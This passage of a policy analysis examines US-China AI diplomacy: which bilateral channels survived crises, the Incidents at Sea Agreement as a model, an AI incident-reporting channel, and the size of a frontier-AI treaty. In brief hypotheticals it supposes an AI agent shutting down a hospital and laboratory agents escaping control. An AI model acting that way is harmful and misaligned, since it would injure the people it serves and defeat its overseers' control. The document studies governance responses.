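How much criticism these proposals face will depend mostly on their content. The nuclear statement was easy to defend, but a detailed form for reporting AI accidents would be harder. Hawks in Congress might ignore experts who discuss such a form, then attack it when an American agency has to fill one in and send it to Beijing, so low publicity mostly delays opposition to proposals of this kind.

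The delay can still be useful. Experts could test the form on an invented accident, find the questions neither side would answer, and remove them before any official has to take responsibility for the form. But if the work stays secret for long, critics could also complain that Americans had drafted policy in private with retired Chinese colonels. Publishing it early, as Brookings and Tsinghua eventually did with their glossary, lets critics object while it is still only a proposal. It also makes the talks less private, so Chinese participants in particular might be more careful about what they say.

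## Which venues kept working when relations worsened

The official AI talks have not yet faced a serious crisis between the United States and China, so older channels are the best guide to how they might fare in one. Beijing has repeatedly cut off channels with Washington over Taiwan, and most later reopened. Some channels that recovered well from a crisis ended when a new US president took office.

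### What Beijing cut in 2022

When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cut eight channels in one day, according to *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

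Washington probably wanted most of these at least as much as Beijing did, so cutting them punished the Americans and did little harm to China. The list does not include trade. That fits the view that economic consultations, which now contain the AI dialogue, are harder to interrupt, although the two governments had less trade diplomacy under way in 2022. Beijing would be tempted to cut an incident channel if it saw the channel mainly as a favour to the Americans.

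Climate talks resumed after about three months, cooperation on drugs after about fifteen, and the maritime talks after about twenty. Cooperation on drugs and migration continued after the change of US president in 2025. According to Global Times, Xi Jinping said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that cooperation in both areas had brought positive results.

### The balloon and the arms-control talks

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon said that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Washington had also just withheld contact by postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing because of the balloon,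 and he did not go until June.

The incident channel could fail in the same way. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the first notice would arrive when Chinese officials were angriest. An official who needed a minister's permission to reply might leave it unanswered. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that technical staff will acknowledge every notice, even when relations are bad.

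UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 and agreed to restore it in November 2023, but that the two sides then had little contact through it. The Foreign Ministry's list of August 2022 doesn't mention a hotline, so Beijing may have stopped using it without a formal announcement. Defence officials are now trying again through a new working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

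In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, their first such talks in almost five years.

Beijing did not announce a similar suspension of the AI talks. It agreed in August to hold a second round, and in November Xi accepted the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. China's department for North America had led the AI talks, while its arms control department handled the suspended talks. This division may have helped keep the dispute from spreading to the AI talks. But no second round followed, so the AI talks gained little from avoiding suspension.

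### A climate channel that survived Taiwan but not an election

The climate channel recovered quickly because both leaders wanted it back. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Bali in November 2022 to resume the talks, and their envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, already knew each other well. A year later the two countries issued the Sunnylands statement, named after the California estate where the envoys had met. Both governments promised that their next national climate targets would cover all greenhouse gases, and they started a working group on climate action.

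New climate envoys took over in 2024 and the working group met. By then the climate channel had the subjects, staff and regular contact that the AI talks lacked. But Donald Trump took office in January 2025, ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and left the envoy's post empty. Chinese officials no longer had an American counterpart who wanted to meet, so the channel ended without any new quarrel between the two governments.

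Because the channel depended on leaders, they could restart it in a day at the Bali meeting after Beijing had suspended it for months. But this dependence also exposed it to an American election, since a working group can prepare meetings but cannot make a reluctant president send anyone.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing and blocking each other, and some collided. In May 1972 the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. It required captains to signal their manoeuvres and stay clear of the other side's formations. It barred them from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships or shining searchlights at their bridges. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail.

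Each navy reported incidents through its attachés, the officers posted to its embassies. Naval delegations met once a year, alternating between the two countries, to review these incidents. The meetings attracted little publicity, so neither government had much to gain by walking out. A captain who pointed a gun at an American destroyer also knew that his admirals might have to explain it at the next meeting.

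The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. But a dispute after the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there, which the agreement had not settled.

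The agreement probably changed how captains behaved. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. However, he had an interest in praising a navy programme, and the agreement may not account for all of the decline, because relations had also improved for other reasons in the early 1970s.

The US-China maritime talks look similar but have been easier to interrupt. The 1998 agreement behind them set up consultations, but the two militaries didn't adopt detailed rules for encounters until 2014. Chinese officials have also complained that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. Soviet warships sailed near American fleets around the world, so both superpowers wanted protection from collisions. Beijing therefore gave up less by cancelling the talks in 2022 than Moscow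 would have by ending its own.

The maritime talks have since become regular again. The two navies met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, days after the United States tightened its chip rules. They reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters over the past year and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

The naval model may suit AI accidents because both countries have laboratories whose agents could escape, so either country could need to send or receive a warning. But when two ships collide, both captains know it happened, whereas an AI company may be the only witness to a breach, and its logs may be misleading. An annual review of AI incidents would need a way to check the evidence, or it would cover only the cases each side chose to admit.

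### The record of the AI venues

| Venue | Meetings by early December 2026 | Longest gap | Shocks met | Texts both governments endorsed | Known change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meetings that discussed AI | 5 | 18 months | New US president and trade war in 2025; chip rule and Nvidia affair in 2026 | Nuclear sentence of 2024; dialogue and incident channel of 2026 | None |
| Official AI dialogue | 2; a third planned for 27 November 2026 is unconfirmed | 28 months | New US president and trade war in 2025; chip rule and Nvidia affair in 2026 | Prepared the 2026 incident channel | None |
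| UN Global Dialogue and related resolutions | 1 Global Dialogue | Too new to judge | New US president in 2025 | Two resolutions in 2024 and one in 2025 | None |
| AI summits | 4 | 12 months | New US president in 2025 | Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | Some companies published safety frameworks |
| REAIM summits on military AI | 3 | 19 months | New US president in 2025 | 2023 call to action | None |
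| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | 14 by June 2026 | Not public | Pandemic; 2022 Taiwan crisis; new US presidents in 2021 and 2025 | None; experts published a glossary | None proven |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 5 | 10 months | New US president in 2025 | None; scientists signed five statements | None proven |

The longest gap in the official dialogue lasted slightly more than 28 months, from the Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 to the New York exchange around 21 September 2026. Biden was president for the first eight months and Trump for the other twenty, so the change of government did not start the gap, though it did prolong it.

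China's commerce ministry described the New York exchange as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This description was accurate but omitted the earlier talks in Geneva, where a different ministry led the Chinese delegation.

The table does not count the understanding on military AI that American officials reported from Shenzhen, because Beijing has not confirmed it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so outsiders could not tell whether officers had begun to act differently.

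Venues that met more often have not produced more government commitments. The experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have met most often, but they cannot make commitments for either government. Presidents have met to discuss AI only five times, but those meetings produced the sentence on nuclear weapons and the agreement to build an incident channel. The AI summits kept to a fairly regular schedule, partly by moving away from their original subject.

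### Few cases, and none assigned at random

Seven AI venues and a few older channels are too few for a statistical comparison, and they overlap. The same two presidents approved the dialogue and the incident channel, and some Chinese experts appear in both unofficial series. The change of American president in 2025 affected every AI venue in the table, so it does not provide seven independent tests.

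Governments also choose where to discuss each subject. If they send the easy subjects to one kind of venue, it will look durable even if it does nothing to protect the talks. Suppose talks on an easy subject have an 80 percent chance of surviving a crisis and talks on a hard one have a 40 percent chance, whatever the venue. If four-fifths of the subjects given to experts are easy, but only one-fifth of those given to officials are, expert talks will survive 72 percent of the time and official talks 48 percent.

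Selection can also leave unofficial dialogues with the harder subjects. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams took up military AI years before their governments did, partly because officials found it too sensitive. The dialogue's survival is more impressive if the subject was hard, but the teams had an easier task than their governments would have had, because they never had to agree on what either military would do.

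The best comparisons are between channels that faced the same shock. Beijing cut eight official channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, while the unofficial AI dialogue continued. Trump's arrival in office ended the climate channel but not the maritime talks or cooperation on drugs. These comparisons are still imperfect because the channels dealt with different subjects.

### Crises and changes of government

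Official bilateral channels are most at risk in a crisis between the two countries, because either government can stop them on its own to show anger without a sanction or a military threat. Military contacts are especially vulnerable in disputes over Taiwan. Multilateral meetings are safer because another country sends the invitations, and a government that stays away leaves its rival free to speak to everyone else.

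A change of government threatens a venue when the new leader's supporters dislike its subject or its form. Climate talks ended in 2025 because Trump opposed climate policy, not because he was angrier with China than Biden had been. The United States also refused to endorse the Paris summit's text that year and later opposed the UN's AI panel. Cooperation on drugs continued because politicians in both American parties want China to restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The maritime talks probably benefited from covering a practical subject that few voters notice.

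The official AI dialogue failed for a third reason, neglect. It stopped meeting before Biden left office, although there had been no crisis and neither side had suspended it. Trump's election then removed the people who might have revived it. The trade consultations partly protect the new dialogue from neglect, but the new dialogue has not faced a dispute as serious as the one in August 2022.

It might also struggle with another change of president. A Democrat would probably like the subject but might not want a Treasury secretary to run it, while a Republican opposed to dealing with China could let it lapse. Giving the incident channel a permanent office would help because a new president would then have to close something that already worked, though the climate channel shows that even this might not be enough.

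American states offer one way to keep some cooperation going. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian that federal progress might be slow but California could go first in building trust and rules (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). California kept up climate contacts with China during Trump's first term, and many leading AI companies are based there. But a state cannot make treaties with China or receive a warning about a threat to American nuclear systems.

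### Staff, hosts and leaders

Specialist staff and a fixed meeting schedule seem to protect a channel mainly from neglect. The Incidents at Sea Agreement had both and lasted, while the first AI dialogue lapsed within months without them. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 even though they had military staff and regular meetings. The staff and schedule may have helped the talks restart, since officers already had a procedure to return to, but Biden and Xi first had to agree to resume them.

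*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Regular meetings will help more if the participants have work to do between sessions. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November dialogue to define a major risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents and decide what happens when a government fails to report one. Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Specialists could test ideas like these on past incidents and compare the results at each meeting.

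Meeting in a third country makes it easier for rivals to attend, and neutral ground has made the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings easier to arrange. But a third-country host is neither necessary nor sufficient for a venue to survive. The American and Soviet navies visited each other instead. France could not persuade the United States to sign in Paris, and China's attendance in New Delhi depended partly on its relations with India.

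The host can still matter after a crisis, when a visit to the rival's capital looks like giving in. UA.News reported that the American admiral Samuel Paparo and the Chinese general Yang Zhibin met in Canada in August 2026, the first in-person talks between commanders at that level in two years. Beijing had cancelled such talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They resumed while relations were improving, so Canada may have been more a convenient place to meet than a reason the talks resumed.

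China Focus gives three other reasons why unofficial AI dialogues survived. Their participants study dangers that both countries share, they belong to dense professional networks, and until recently no international scientific body was assessing AI risk. The UN panel now does this, so the third reason should weaken. If the dialogues still attract the same scientists, the shared dangers and professional networks probably matter more.

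Leaders can restart a channel faster than anyone else. Biden and Xi revived the climate talks in Bali, and Trump and Xi revived the AI talks in Beijing. At their November meeting, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. This arrangement is weak because it depends on the two leaders, and Trump has to leave office in January 2029.

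For now, Trump and Xi both have reasons to protect the relationship. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Xi also wants stability before a Communist Party congress in 2027, at which observers expect him to win a fourth term.

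Beijing's restraint after the November chip rule supports this explanation. On 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although letting the pause expire would have been an easy way to retaliate. By then, Jensen Huang had returned to Nvidia after Trump lobbied the company to take him back. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what to do, but might still act.

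Within a week, on 30 November, the US government warned companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and China's commerce ministry called the warning malicious interference, according to Global Times' *China rejects US business risk warning*. The ministry also complained about limits on renting computing power abroad and about Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, United Daily News reported. In the reported statement, the ministry did not threaten to leave the AI dialogue, even though the US Treasury leads the American side. This is better evidence of Beijing's patience than of the dialogue's strength, because the same leaders wanted calm everywhere else too.

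These cases suggest that leaders are best at starting or reviving talks, and staff at keeping them going when leaders lose interest. Neither can guarantee that the other side will reply in a crisis. The Incidents at Sea Agreement kept going under five American presidents, most of whom had little reason to think about it. Both navies also wanted to avoid the accidents it covered, an advantage that no office can create.

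### Should a binding treaty begin with few parties?

The case for starting with few countries rests partly on how fast AI is developing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments must approve a change. If each member has a 90 percent chance of approving a new rule and all must agree, two members will adopt it 81 percent of the time, ten members about 35 percent of the time, and 29 members, the number of countries that founded China's AI organisation, about 5 percent of the time.

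The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, but this threshold would probably need frequent changes because developers keep finding ways to build better models with the same amount of computing. A threshold that was safe one year might be too high a few years later. The two founding members would also know the most about the technology and have the most to give up.

But the draft considers a two-country deal insufficient. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the coalition would try to bring in nearly every other state, offering benefits such as access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing economic sanctions.

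The counterargument is that other countries would have to obey rules that two governments had written for themselves. The draft would require any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. That could affect a university in Brazil or a small company in France. Their governments could eventually gain seats on the council, but only after the founders had settled the main terms.

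China once made this complaint itself. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, then opened the treaty to other countries, and more than 100 joined. China called the treaty a fraud that protected the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb the next year. France also refused to sign. Starting with three countries produced a treaty quickly, but the treaty did not stop the governments that most wanted to catch up from testing.

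Beijing still presents wider participation as a matter of fairness. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the foreign ministry pointed to the UN, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussions that followed. Beijing would therefore find it awkward to defend a treaty run by two powers to its partners, although such a treaty would give China the equal status it wants from Washington.

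Narrow agreements are also easier to abandon. If two countries each independently have a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, their agreement has a 19 percent chance of ending that year. A treaty with 100 members would survive the loss of one. The Paris climate agreement continued after the United States left in 2020, so Biden could rejoin a working institution a few months later. The bilateral climate channel left no similar institution for a future president to join.

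Wide membership would preserve a frontier AI treaty's rules and make leaving more embarrassing, but it would not replace American participation. The treaty might continue without the United States, but most of the activity it was meant to control would be outside it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. Deciding whether to include few or many countries is easier for a more modest agreement, because two governments can begin exchanging incident notices without imposing rules on other countries or limits on their laboratories.

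The Incidents at Sea Agreement spread to other countries. The Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain in 1986 and West Germany in 1988, and in 2014 more than 20 navies, including the American and Chinese ones, adopted a shared code for unexpected encounters at sea. Washington and Beijing could likewise publish the form they use for AI incidents and let other governments adopt it. An Australian hospital, for example, would then have a better chance of receiving a warning, even if Australia had no part in writing the form.
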